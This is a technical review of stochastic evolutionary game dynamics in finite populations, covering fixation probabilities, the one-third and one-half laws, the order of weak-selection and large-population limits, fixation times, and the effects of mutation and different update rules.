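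Souza and colleagues showed that if w stays fixed while N grows, replacing sums with integrals leaves an error that never disappears. Sample and Allen give an example with w = 1, a = e, b = 2e and c = d = 4, where e ≈ 2.718. For the fixation probability of a single C in a very large population, an integral approximation that Antal and Scheuring published in 2006 gives 0.132, but the correct limit is 0.167.

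### Chance or selection: the role of Nw

Traulsen and colleagues used the continuous formula to reconcile two results that appear to contradict each other for games in which each type is the better reply to itself. In the classical theory, a few mutants can never displace the residents, but under the one-third law, selection sometimes favours this replacement. Both results follow from the same process, the classical one when Nw is large and the one-third law when Nw is small. They add that simulations had not yet demonstrated such replacements because simulations usually use strong selection.

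Near x = 0 the fixation probability of a mutant is 1/S(1) times the neutral value, so selection favours the mutant if S(1) < 1. Traulsen and colleagues solved S(1) = 1 numerically for a family of games with a = 1, b = 0, d = 2 and c = 3 − 2/x*, where x* is the unstable rest point that C has to pass. The solution is the highest barrier at which selection still favours C:

| Nw | Highest barrier x* |
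|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.034 |

The threshold moves smoothly from one third towards zero. The intermediate values hold only for this family, because for a given Nw the threshold depends on the individual payoffs as well as on x*. The one-third law therefore has no equivalent for, say, Nw = 10.

In the four-round game between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, the barrier is 1/5. With w = 0.001, selection favours a single tit-for-tat player in populations from N = 10 to about 12,000. Its fixation probability is 1.27 times the neutral value at N = 1,000 and 4% of the neutral value at N = 50,000. With the same small w, the one-third law therefore holds for this game at N = 1,000 but fails at N = 50,000.

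The one-third law requires w to fall faster than 1/N as the population size N grows. *Fixation in large populations* (Chalub and Souza, 2014) distinguishes three regimes by the limit of N times the largest difference in log fitness. The regime is "selection-driven" if this product grows without limit, "balanced" if it approaches a nonzero constant, and "quasi-neutral" if it goes to zero. The one-third law belongs to the quasi-neutral regime. With w = 1/√N, selection weakens as the population grows, but Nw = √N still grows without limit, so the regime is selection-driven.

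### Weak selection first, or large N first

Many papers take both limits, small w and large N, without specifying their order. Jeong and colleagues named the two orders in 2014, and Sample and Allen defined them formally. A statement holds with *weak selection first* if, for every sufficiently large N, it is true for all w below some bound that may depend on N. It holds with *large N first* if, for every sufficiently small w, it is true for all N above some bound that may depend on w. Nw can be as small as necessary in the first case and as large as necessary in the second.

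The two approximations for a constant advantage s, 1/N + s/2 and s, come from these two orders and can differ widely. With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, so that Ns = 100, the expression 1/N + s/2 gives 0.0051, just over half the exact probability of 0.0099. With s = 0.001 and N = 100, so that Ns = 0.1, the same expression gives 0.0105, which matches the exact value, while s alone is about a tenth of it.

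For a game with weak selection first, Sample and Allen recover

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d),

and with it the one-third law. With large N first, the result is quite different:

- If b > d and a + b > c + d, then ρ_C ≈ w(b − d).
- If b > d and a + b = c + d, then ρ_C ≈ w(b − d)/2.
- Otherwise, ρ_C is zero to first order in w.

The condition on b and d and the condition on the sums reflect different parts of the mutant's path. A rare C in a huge population meets almost only D players, so its advantage is w(b − d). If this is positive, the mutant's line survives the early steps with probability of about w(b − d), just as a mutant with a constant advantage s survives with probability s. If it is negative, C must pass through unfavourable states whose number grows with N, and its chance of fixation becomes negligible.

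If the two types coexist, C can survive without taking over, because selection turns against it once its share exceeds x*. The population then fluctuates around x* until chance leaves it with only C or no C. Which outcome occurs depends on the integral of the payoff difference over C's share from 0 to 1, which equals (a + b − c − d)/2.

In a very large population C therefore beats a neutral mutant essentially only if b > d and a + b ≥ c + d. The exceptions are ties with b = d. This requirement is stricter than the one-third law, since the two inequalities together imply a + 2b > c + 2d. The results by type of game are:

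| Game | Weak selection first | Large N first |
|---|---|---|
| C dominates | C beats a neutral mutant | C beats a neutral mutant |
| Each type better when common | only if x* < 1/3 | never |
| Each type better when rare | only if x* > 1/3 | only if x* ≥ 1/2 |
| D dominates | never | never |

The table omits borderline cases where x* is exactly 1/3. A reader who applies the one-third law to a large population with a fixed w will get the wrong answer in both mixed cases.

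The comparison between the two types is safer. Sample and Allen prove that ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if a + b > c + d in either order of limits, and that b > c decides a tie. The continuous approximation gives the reason, because

ρ_C/ρ_D ≈ exp[Nw(a + b − c − d)/2].

Changing Nw makes the ratio more or less extreme but never affects whether it is above or below 1. Results about which of two strategies is more likely to replace the other therefore carry over between small and large populations much better than results about whether either one is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

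These two orders are the extremes. Sample and Allen note that w and N can also approach their limits together, in infinitely many ways, and suggest that the results for these will lie between the extremes.

### Coexistence that does not last

The derivation of the replicator equation uses a fixed time span as N grows. It doesn't cover the case where N is fixed, however large, and the process runs until only one type remains, which eventually happens even in a coexistence game.

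The fixation formula shows which type wins. Define the fitness potential as V(x) = −∫₀ˣ Δπ(z) dz, so that S(x) is the integral of e^{NwV}. When Nw is large, nearly all of this integral comes from where V is highest. In a coexistence game, V is lowest at x* and rises towards both ends. If V is higher at x = 0 than at x = 1, S reaches almost its full value near x = 0, so φ is close to 1 unless C's initial share is tiny, and C almost surely takes over. If V is higher at x = 1, D almost surely takes over.

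The heights are V(0) = 0 and V(1) = −(a + b − c − d)/2, which are equal only if x* = 1/2. This is the one-half law that Chalub and Souza proposed in 2014. If x* is outside a small interval around 1/2, a coexistence game in a large population has the same long-run outcome as a game in which one type dominates. If x* is exactly 1/2, each type wins with a probability of about one half from almost any starting mixture.

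In Ficici and Pollack's Hawk–Dove game, the replicator equation has a stable rest point at 7/12 hawks, so a population that starts there keeps 42% doves forever. Under the Moran process with N = 1,000 and w = 0.001, a population that starts at the same point ends as all hawks with a probability of about 99%.

When Nw is large enough, even a small departure of x* from 1/2 makes one strategy almost certain to win. Suppose b − d = 1.02 and c − a = 0.98, so that x* = 0.51. From an even mixture, C wins with probability about 0.54 when Nw = 10, 0.88 when Nw = 100 and practically 1 when Nw = 1,000.

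In 2026 Chalub and Souza turned this into a general test of when the two models agree in the long run. They let w shrink as N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, so selection weakens while Nw still grows. They call the Moran process and the replicator equation *compatible* if starting shares that lead to the same end state under the equation also have the same fixation probability in the limit. A stable mixture then appears as a plateau, a range of starting shares over which the fixation probability is nearly constant and strictly between 0 and 1.

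Two-player games pass this test if one type dominates, if each type does better when common, or if the types coexist at exactly x* = 1/2. All other coexistence games fail it, with plateaus that exist at moderate N but move to 0 or 1 as N grows. In games with more than two players, payoffs are not linear in x, so the potential can have several peaks, and a lasting plateau requires at least two peaks tied for highest. Chalub and Souza show how to construct a Moran process with a long-lived mixture at a chosen share other than 1/2, but this may require games with many players.

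A modeller who wants a finite version of a Hawk–Dove game with, say, 70% hawks can use either the ordinary two-player game or the larger game. The two-player game behaves correctly for a long time but gives the wrong fixation probabilities. The larger game gets both right but can no longer be interpreted simply as pairwise contests. It also requires peaks of equal height, and a slight change in payoffs makes one higher and removes the plateau in the limit.

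### Progress along a random path

Biologists often read Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to mean that mean fitness never falls in a constant environment. This can fail in games. In the donation game, for example, mean fitness is 1 − w + wx(g − h), which falls as defectors spread.

Yu, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic*, looked for a replacement in the weak-selection Fokker–Planck equation. They compared the probability density of reaching a share x at time t under selection with the density under neutral drift from the same starting share x₀. The ratio of the two densities is approximately

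R(x) = constant × exp[(Nw/2) ∫ Δπ(y) dy], with the integral running from x₀ to x.

R(x) does not depend on how long the population takes to reach x. A path to x is more likely than under neutral drift if R(x) is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

They then asked how the average of R over all possible paths changes with time. The rate of change is the average of

x(1 − x)R(x)[¾Nw²Δπ² + ½w(a − b − c + d)].

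In a game with an unstable barrier, a − b − c + d is positive and the average always rises. In a coexistence game, a − b − c + d is negative, and the average is certain to rise only if Nw is large. Yu and colleagues propose this average as a better measure of evolutionary progress than mean fitness.

R can be interpreted as a ratio of densities only in the early part of the process, because the derivation drops an exponent of order Nw²t. For large Nw this part can be short. The paper also states that the average stays constant in every game with a − b − c + d = 0, which is incorrect for the donation game. There Δπ is −h, so the bracket equals ¾Nw²h² and the average rises. The mistake comes from writing Δπ as (a − b − c + d)(x − x*), which is impossible when Δπ is constant and no rest point x* exists.

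### Many types and continuous strategies

With more than two strategies, the population's state is a list of shares instead of a single number, and no exact formula for the fixation probability exists in general. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, a follow-up to the 2005 derivation, extended the Fokker–Planck equation to any number of strategies and added mutation. The equation's diffusion term again vanishes as 1/N.

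*Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* solves the equation for the fixation probabilities to first order. The solution is the neutral one, in which each type takes over with a probability equal to its share, plus a correction proportional to the strength of selection. The noise has its neutral form at this order, so the correction satisfies an equation whose coefficients are polynomials in the shares. If fitness is a polynomial in the shares, so is the correction, and its coefficients can be found by solving a set of linear equations. For three types in pairwise games, there are at most nine unknown coefficients for each type, whatever the population size. The exact calculation would need one unknown for each possible state, or about half a million for N = 1,000.

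For constant fitness the answer is short. If type j has share x_j and advantage s_j, and s̄ is the average advantage in the population, type j takes over with probability

φ_j ≈ x_j + (N/2)x_j(s_j − s̄),

for any number of types. Suppose a population of 100 has 10% of a type with advantage 0.004, 10% of a type with advantage 0.002 and 80% of a type with no advantage. The average advantage is 0.0006, and the three types take over with probabilities 0.117, 0.107 and 0.776. A rival's advantage affects a type only through the average, which is a consequence of stopping at first order. The method requires selection below order 1/N, so it belongs to the quasi-neutral end of the range and can't describe a strong competition between several good mutants.

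Almi and colleagues removed the restriction to a finite list of types in 2026. In their version of the Moran process, strategies can come from a continuum, such as all probabilities of cooperating between 0 and 1 or all the acoustic frequencies at which a bird could sing. The payoff of a strategy may depend in any continuous way on the make-up of the population. They prove which equation the process approaches when N grows and w goes to zero, and the answer depends on how much real time each step represents. In terms of Nw, their cases are:

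| As N grows | One unit of time corresponds to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| w → 0 but Nw → ∞ | about 1/w generations | replicator equation |
| Nw → constant | about N generations | replicator equation with neutral drift |
| Nw → 0 | about N generations | neutral drift only |

The proof confirms for a continuum of strategies the limits that the Fokker–Planck equation suggests for two. Selection takes about 1/w generations to change the population noticeably and neutral drift takes about N, so the faster of the two determines the limit. For two strategies, the middle row gives the equation that Kimura used in population genetics. If w does not go to zero and payoffs are not negative, selection also determines the limit, which is a replicator equation with a modified rate of change, as in the adjusted equation of 2005.

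## 2006 to 2009: time to fixation and recurrent mutation

A fixation probability gives the chance of a takeover but not how long the takeover lasts. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, showed that this time grows exponentially with N in games where each type does better when it is rare. One such game has a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, with fitness equal to payoff, and its replicator equation settles at 60% C. In a large population, a single C mutant eventually takes over with a probability of about 3/4, but by their formula each additional individual multiplies the time by about 1.22. A population of 100 needs more than 100 million births and deaths, compared with 9,900 for a neutral mutant, and anyone who looks at it in the meantime will almost certainly find a mixture.

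With a fixed selection intensity, the average time of a successful takeover grows with N as follows:

| Game | Steps to takeover |
|---|---|
| One type dominates | N ln N |
| Each type better when common | N ln N |
| The types tie | N² |
| Each type better when rare | exponential in N |

In games where each type does better when common, a single mutant is exponentially unlikely to reach fixation in a large population, but fixation is fast when it happens.

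### The recursion for the time

Let t(i) be the average number of steps until one type is gone, starting with i individuals of type C. One step passes, and the process continues from wherever that step has led:

t(i) = 1 + T⁻(i)t(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)]t(i) + T⁺(i)t(i + 1),

with t(0) = t(N) = 0. Apart from the 1, this is the equation for the fixation probability φ(i). Rearranging it as before gives

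t(i + 1) − t(i) = γ(i)[t(i) − t(i − 1)] − 1/T⁺(i).

Dividing the equation for φ by T⁺ leaves only the ratio γ. In the equation for the time, the same division turns the added 1 into 1/T⁺, so the time depends on T⁺ as well as γ.

Let τ(i) be the average time over only those runs in which C takes over. Traulsen and Hauert show that the product φ(i)τ(i) satisfies the same recursion, with φ(i)/T⁺(i) in place of 1/T⁺(i). Solving it for a single mutant and collecting terms gives

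τ = Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} φ(i)[1 − φ(i)] / (T⁺(i)[φ(i + 1) − φ(i)]).

The i-th term is the average number of steps that a successful takeover spends with i individuals of type C.

Under neutral drift, φ(i) = i/N and T⁺(i) = i(N − i)/N², so every term equals N. A successful neutral mutant therefore takes

τ = N(N − 1)

steps, or N − 1 generations. In a population of 20 that is 380 steps. The average over all neutral mutants, successful or not, is only N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or 71 steps, because most of them soon die out.

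### Why v drops out

Antal and Scheuring also proved that a single C that takes over a population of D needs, on average, exactly as long as a single D that takes over a population of C. This holds for any payoffs, population size and selection intensity. In the donation game with three individuals, g = 3, h = 1 and w = 0.1, a cooperator takes over with probability 0.25 and a defector with probability 0.42, but both need an average of 5.95 steps when they succeed.

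This follows from the formula for τ. Exchanging the two types turns φ(i) into 1 − φ(i), which leaves the numerator unchanged. It also turns the denominator into T⁻(i)[φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], which equals the original denominator by the equation for φ. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (2026) restates the result for constant fitness, where mutants of relative fitness r and 1/r have the same expected fixation time. For example, a mutant with half the residents' fitness rarely takes over, but when it does, it takes as long on average as a mutant with twice their fitness.

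This symmetry restricts the effect of weak selection. Write the payoff difference as

Δπ(i) = u(i − N/2) + m, with m = v + uN/2,

so that m is the difference when half the population is C. Counting D individuals instead of C and reversing the sign of the difference leaves u as it is and turns m into −m. The first-order correction to τ is a multiple of u plus a multiple of m. Since τ is the same for both types, the multiple of m must equal its own negative, so it is zero. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated what remains:

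τ ≈ N(N − 1) − w·u·N²(N − 1)(N − 2)/36.

A constant payoff advantage changes the time spent in individual states, but to first order these changes cancel. While the fitter type is rare, the mean fitness is close to the residents' lower fitness, so the fitter type reproduces relatively often and the number of C players changes more frequently. Once the fitter type is common, the mean fitness is higher and the few remaining residents rarely reproduce, so the number changes less frequently.

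Altrock and Traulsen found that when the average includes mutants that fail, the first-order correction instead depends on v and not on u. Most mutants disappear while they are rare, when the payoff difference is approximately v.

Tit-for-tat against unconditional defection over four rounds has the payoffs 12, 3, 8 and 4. With N = 20, u = (12 − 3 − 8 + 4)/19 = 5/19, and the factor N²(N − 1)(N − 2)/36 is 3,800. At w = 0.01 the correction is −0.01 × (5/19) × 3,800 = −10, so the time falls from 380 steps to about 370. The exact sum gives 370.7. When a single tit-for-tat player's strategy takes over the population, it does so in about 18.5 generations, only half a generation sooner than without selection.

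Antal and Scheuring had expected tit-for-tat to reach fixation quickly. They evaluated the exact fixation time for about 50,000 random payoff tables at each population size from 2 to 100. Whenever selection opposed the invasion of each type by the other, a successful mutant took no longer to fix than a neutral one. When selection favoured the replacement of each type by the other, a successful mutant was never faster than a neutral one. Both patterns are conjectures from numerical evidence, without a proof.

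### Better mutants that take longer

The correction is positive if u is negative, that is, if C's advantage shrinks as C becomes more common. This can happen even if C earns more than D in every state, so a mutant that is always better can take longer to spread than a neutral one. The constant part m of Δπ gives the mutant its advantage but has no first-order effect on the time. The other part, u(i − N/2), favours C when C is in the minority and D when C is in the majority, as in a coexistence game, and so delays the population near an even mixture.

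*Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes* (Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) named the effect. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (Altrock, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) studied it in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 20 individuals. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 0.1. A single defector's average payoff is about 4.1 higher than the cooperators', and the gap shrinks to about 0.4 when one cooperator remains. With fitness an exponential function of payoff, a successful defector takes longer to fix than a neutral mutant, which needs 380 steps, for selection intensities up to about 0.07. The increase is at most about 4%. Under extremely strong selection, the defector needs only about 71 steps. Defection spreads quickly at first, and the delay comes in the last steps.

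The 2012 paper also includes a smaller model that makes the cause easier to see. The population has four individuals, and the number of mutants changes at every step. With two or three mutants, the number is equally likely to rise or fall. With one mutant, it rises with probability (1 + s)/2, where s is between 0 and 1. At s = 0, a single mutant takes over with probability 1/4, in 5 steps on average. At s = 1, a single mutant can't die out, so it always takes over, but it needs 9 steps on average. The average counts only runs in which the mutant takes over. At s = 0, many runs that fall back to one mutant then die out, so they aren't counted. At s = 1, those runs recover and are counted, and their extra steps raise the average.

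The delay in the Prisoner's Dilemma is small and occurs only for selection intensities of order 1/N or below. But the delay can reach 400% in models that Altrock and colleagues studied in the 2010 paper, where mutants have an advantage only while their number is below a threshold and are neutral above it. The largest relative delay in these models hardly depends on N, although the range of selection intensities that produces a delay still shrinks like 1/N. They also found the effect in the Wright–Fisher process.

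### Rare mutation

Without mutation, the process ends when one type takes over. If each offspring mutates to the other type with a small probability μ, neither pure state is absorbing, and the population keeps moving between them. We then compare the types by their *abundance*, the average share of the population each holds over a long time.

Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, proved that as μ goes to zero, the population spends nearly all its time at all-C or all-D. From all-D, a C mutant appears with probability μ per step and takes over with probability ρ_C, so the population switches to all-C at the rate μρ_C. It switches back at the rate μρ_D. In the long run the two kinds of switch are equally frequent, which requires

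(share of time at all-C) × ρ_D = (share of time at all-D) × ρ_C.

The share of time at all-C is therefore ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D). This is exact for any selection intensity in the limit of rare mutation. If the mutation probabilities differ, each fixation probability is multiplied by the probability of the mutation that produces that mutant.

Mutation has to be rare enough for one type to take over before the next mutant arrives, and the times calculated above show how rare that is. A neutral mutant takes up to about N² steps to fix or die out, so μ has to be well below 1/N². Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) state this condition in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. In a coexistence game under fixed selection, the required μ is exponentially small in N. At any realistic mutation rate, a large population playing such a game stays near its mixture of the two types, so the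 two fixation probabilities are of little use for predicting what an observer would see.

### The ratio of the fixation probabilities

To first order, ρ_D/ρ_C is 1 − w(N − 1)Δπ(N/2), as shown earlier. Writing Δπ(N/2) out in the payoffs gives

ρ_D/ρ_C ≈ 1 − (w/2)[a(N − 2) + bN − cN − d(N − 2)].

C is therefore the more common type under weak selection and rare mutation if

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

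In a large population this becomes risk dominance, a + b > c + d. If individuals also play against themselves, this simpler condition is exact for every N.

With the tit-for-tat payoffs and N = 20, the left side is 12 × 18 + 3 × 20 = 276 and the right side is 8 × 20 + 4 × 18 = 232. The difference of 44, times w/2 = 0.005, is 0.22, so a single tit-for-tat player is about 1.22 times as likely to take over as a single defector. The exact ratio is 1.226. With rare and symmetric mutation, the population then consists entirely of tit-for-tat players about 55% of the time. Biased mutation can easily outweigh such weak selection. The share rises to 71% if defectors' offspring mutate twice as often as those of tit-for-tat players, and falls to 38% if the bias is reversed.

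This condition is easier to satisfy than the requirement that a mutant's fixation probability exceed 1/N, the value for a neutral mutant. In the four-round game, tit-for-tat is the more common type when N is at least 6, but its fixation probability exceeds 1/N only when N is at least 10. With three rounds, its fixation probability never exceeds 1/N under weak selection, but it is still the more common type when N is at least 13.

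Fudenberg and colleagues set fitness equal to payoff and assumed equal mutation probabilities. They proved that if b > c and a > d, C is the more common type at every population size. Under these conditions, the fitness of C when there are i C individuals is always higher than the fitness of D when there are i D individuals, so every factor in the numerator of ρ_C/ρ_D exceeds a matching factor in the denominator. If b > c but a < d, which type is more common can depend on N. They also found that the risk-dominant strategy can be the less common type in large populations when selection is this strong.

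### Any mutation rate

When mutation is frequent, both types are always present and fixation probabilities no longer apply. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen proved that for two strategies with symmetric mutation, the condition

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

still decides which type is more abundant, at every mutation rate and every population size. If the transition probabilities depend on payoffs only through Δπ, it also holds at every selection intensity. This covers the Moran process with exponential fitness. For fitness 1 − w + wπ, it holds only in the limit of weak selection.

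The proof again uses symmetry. Suppose the two sides of the condition are equal. Then Δπ(i) = −Δπ(N − i), so C's advantage when C has i individuals equals D's advantage when D has i. The chance of gaining a C in one state therefore equals the chance of losing one in the mirror-image state. Over a long time the population is equally often in both states, so the average shares of C and D are equal. Raising a or b makes gains of C more likely in some states and losses less likely, which increases C's average share. Raising c or d does the opposite.

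The threshold can fall at a moderate population size. With a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1, D is more abundant up to N = 17, the two types are equally abundant at N = 18, and C is more abundant from N = 19.

Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2009), in *Mutation-Selection Equilibrium in Games with Multiple Strategies*, calculated how large the difference is under weak selection in a large population. In their model an offspring adopts a random strategy with probability μ, which may be its parent's. For two strategies their result reduces to

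average share of C ≈ 1/2 + Nw(1 − μ)(a + b − c − d) / [8(1 + Nμ)].

The mutation rate appears only in positive factors, so mutation weakens the advantage of the more abundant type but cannot reverse it. For the four-round game with N = 1,000 and w = 0.0001, the average share of tit-for-tat is 53.7% when mutation is very rare, 51.9% at Nμ = 1 and 50.3% at Nμ = 10.

With three or more strategies, the mutation rate can change the ranking. In one of their examples, cooperators get 10 from each other and 1 from defectors, and defectors get 11 from cooperators and 2 from each other. Loners do not take part, so both players get 0 when one of them is a loner. Defectors do better than cooperators against both cooperators and defectors, so without loners they are more abundant at every mutation rate. With loners, cooperators are the most abundant type when Nμ is below 2, because they have a much larger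 advantage over loners than defectors do. Above 2, all three types are usually present together, and defectors are the most abundant.

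## 2006 to 2026: other rules for who reproduces and who dies

In the model of Nowak and colleagues, payoffs affect reproduction, death is random, and each step has one birth and one death. Other rules are just as natural. Food may help an animal live longer rather than have more young, a birth may have to wait for a death, and people may copy each other without anyone dying. These changes barely affect the weak-selection conditions in a population where everyone interacts with everyone, but they matter a great deal when individuals compete only with their neighbours on a network.

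### Selection at death

Suppose that payoffs affect survival. The parent is now a random individual, and each individual's chance of dying is proportional to 1/fitness, the weighting that *A Novel Analytical Method for Evolutionary Graph Theory Problems* (2013) uses for selection at death. Then

T⁺(i) = (i/N) × [(N − i)/f_D] / [i/f_C + (N − i)/f_D]

T⁻(i) = [(N − i)/N] × [i/f_C] / [i/f_C + (N − i)/f_D].

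Dividing the second by the first gives γ(i) = f_D/f_C, as in the Moran process, so every fixation probability is the same at every selection intensity and only the speed differs. For example, in a population of ten with four C, f_C = 1.5 and f_D = 1, the number of C rises with probability 0.277 and falls with probability 0.185, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 when fitness acts at birth. The probability of a fall divided by that of a rise is 2/3 in both cases.

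Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2014), in *The duality of spatial death-birth and birth-death processes*, give a mutant r times the residents' birth rate and d times their death rate. Their example is a cancer cell, which may divide more often than the cells around it, die less often, or both. If the individual that reproduces and the one that dies are both drawn from the whole population, γ is d/r, so doubling the mutant's birth rate has the same effect on its chance of taking over as halving its death rate.

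### Death before birth

Now let a random individual die first, and let the N − 1 survivors compete for its place in proportion to fitness. The number of C rises if a D dies and a C wins the place, and it falls in the opposite case:

T⁺(i) = [(N − i)/N] × i·f_C / [i·f_C + (N − i − 1)f_D]

T⁻(i) = (i/N) × (N − i)f_D / [(i − 1)f_C + (N − i)f_D].

The ratio is

γ(i) = (f_D/f_C) × [i·f_C + (N − i − 1)f_D] / [(i − 1)f_C + (N − i)f_D].

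The two sums in square brackets differ by f_C − f_D, which is wΔπ(i), and under weak selection both are close to N − 1. The fraction they form is therefore about 1 + wΔπ/(N − 1), while f_D/f_C is about 1 − wΔπ as before. Multiplying the two and dropping w² gives

γ(i) ≈ 1 − w × [(N − 2)/(N − 1)] × Δπ(i).

Selection is slightly weaker because the individual that dies doesn't compete to reproduce. Suppose C is the fitter type. D can increase only after a C has died, which leaves one fewer strong competitor. All the Cs still compete after a D has died, which is the only time C can increase.

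The factor is the same in every state, so it shrinks the first-order correction to the neutral fixation probability 1/N without changing its sign. The inequality of the 2004 theorem therefore also holds for this rule when N is above two. The factor is 98/99 in a population of 100 and 1/2 in a population of three. In a population of two it is zero, because the only survivor fills the vacancy whatever its fitness.

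For a constant advantage r, Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, give the exact result

ρ = [(N − 1)/N] × (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−(N−1))).

With N = 10 and r = 1.1, the mutant's fixation probability under this rule is 0.142, compared with 0.148 in the Moran process. Even a mutant of unlimited fitness fails to fix with probability 1/N, because it may be the first to die.

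The factor (N − 2)/(N − 1) depends on excluding the dead individual from the competition for its place, as Hindersin and Traulsen do, and also Zukewich and colleagues. If the dead individual may compete, both sums in square brackets become i·f_C + (N − i)f_D and cancel, so γ(i) is again f_D/f_C. Hindersin and Traulsen consider it illogical for an individual that has really died to compete. It makes sense if the individual instead reconsiders its behaviour and may keep it, a rule called imitation updating.

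Kaveh and colleagues work out both conventions, in which the first individual drawn either can or can't take part in the second draw. When it can, the order of birth and death makes no difference. When it can't, the exact Moran formula holds only if fitness acts in the first step, a condition that *Fast flowing populations are not well mixed* (2017) also states. In that case, the first draw is from the whole population and the second is from one individual fewer, so a random birth followed by fitness-dependent death among the others introduces the same factor as a random death followed by fitness-dependent birth.

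Zukewich and colleagues give the factor for death before birth as (N − 1)/N. This can't be right under their convention, because it would leave half the effect of selection in a population of two, where selection has no effect. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that the difference is negligible in large populations.

### Copying instead of reproducing

In models of cultural change, one individual often compares itself with a single other. Pick two individuals at random. The first adopts the type of the second with a probability that rises with the difference between their payoffs. The usual choice, the Fermi rule, takes its formula from statistical physics:

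probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^{−w(π_other − π_own)}).

An individual copies a model who earns the same payoff with probability 1/2. With w = 0.1 and a model who earns 5 more, the probability is 0.62. An individual also sometimes copies someone who earns less.

The probability of picking a D first and a C as its model is i(N − i)/N², and it is the same the other way round. Hence

T⁺(i) = [i(N − i)/N²] / (1 + e^{−wΔπ(i)})

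T⁻(i) = [i(N − i)/N²] / (1 + e^{wΔπ(i)}),

and the ratio simplifies to γ(i) = e^{−wΔπ(i)}. To first order this is 1 − wΔπ(i), the expression from which the Moran formula for ρ follows. The two processes therefore have the same fixation probability to first order in w, from any starting number of C individuals, although nobody reproduces or dies under the Fermi rule and no background fitness appears in it.

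Wu and colleagues extend this to any copying probability g(wΔπ) that is positive at equal payoffs and has a nonzero slope there. The first-order correction is the Moran correction times 2g′(0)/g(0), so only the scale of w changes. This factor is 1 for the Fermi rule. One variant shifts the Fermi function by a constant α, so that individuals copy less readily. With α = 2, an individual has a probability of 0.12 of copying someone with the same payoff, and the factor is 1.76, because a given payoff difference matters more when copying is otherwise rare. If individuals copy only those who earn more, there is no weak-selection limit, because chance can't move the population against selection and the fixation probability is 0 or 1 however small w is.

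A successful mutant takes longer to take over under the Fermi rule than in the Moran process. Individuals with equal payoffs copy each other only half the time under the Fermi rule, so a successful neutral mutant needs 2N(N − 1) steps instead of N(N − 1). Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, calculated the first-order corrections to these times under selection. In the four-round game between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, with N = 20 and w = 0.01, selection shortens a successful takeover from 760 steps to about 737 under the Fermi rule, and from 380 to about 370 in the Moran process. The two corrections differ slightly even after the Fermi times are halved.

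### Whole generations and lines of ancestry

The Wright–Fisher process replaces a whole generation at once, and each newcomer is C with probability i·f_C divided by the total fitness. The ratio γ does not determine ρ here, but Imhof and Nowak showed in 2006 that the one-third law still holds.

The first-order result follows from the expected share of C. The population ends with a share of 1 or 0, so ρ is the expected final share, which equals the initial share 1/N plus all the expected changes along the way. In one generation the expected change is wx(1 − x)Δπ(x) to first order. This is already proportional to w, so neutral drift gives the averages accurately enough:

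ρ ≈ 1/N + w × (sum over all generations of the neutral average of x(1 − x)Δπ(x)).

In a large population Δπ(x) = (b − d) + (a − b − c + d)x, so the sum depends on the totals of x(1 − x) and x²(1 − x). If the second total is one third of the first, the sum is proportional to (b − d) + (a − b − c + d)/3, which is the payoff difference when a third of the population is C.

In *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012) find this ratio by tracing ancestry, an approach that goes back to Rousset and to Ladret and Lessard. The quantity x(1 − x) is the probability that the first of two randomly drawn individuals is C and the second is D. If the population started with a single C, this happens only when the first individual descends from it and the second does not, so their lines of ancestry have not yet met in a common ancestor.

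The term x²(1 − x) corresponds to drawing three individuals, of which the first two are C and the third is D. Both C individuals descend from the same mutant, so their lines must merge while the third line is still separate. The first merger is equally likely to join any of the three pairs, so it joins the two C lines with probability one third. The remaining two lines then stay separate, on average, for as long as two lines drawn at the outset, so the total is one third of the total for x(1 − x).

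The argument assumes Kingman's coalescent, the standard description of ancestry in a large neutral population, in which ancestral lines merge two at a time and every pair is equally likely to merge. Lessard and Ladret (2007), in *The probability of fixation of a single mutant*, proved the general result for exchangeable models, in which individuals have the same prospects without selection. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, the one-third law holds for every process whose ancestry approaches Kingman's coalescent in large populations. Selection must again be so weak that Nw goes to zero.

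In the Moran process only one birth happens at a time, so three lines can never merge at once. In the Wright–Fisher process three individuals may share a parent, but for N = 100 only one in 298 first mergers joins all three lines. The assumption that triple mergers are negligible fails if single individuals regularly produce a large part of the next generation. If all three lines merge at once as often as any particular pair merges alone, the right pair merges first in only a quarter of cases, and the decisive share of C is one quarter.

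The size of the correction also depends on the process. The Wright–Fisher correction is twice the Moran correction in a large population, as it is for a constant advantage. For the donation game with three individuals, g = 3, h = 1 and w = 0.1, a single cooperator takes over with these probabilities, compared with a neutral value of 0.333:

| Rule | First-order ρ | Exact ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 0.250 | 0.252 |
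| Random parent, death weighted by 1/fitness | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| Random death, survivors compete | 0.292 | 0.290 |
| Fermi rule | 0.250 | 0.254 |
| Wright–Fisher process | 0.167 | 0.182 |

### Networks, where the order matters

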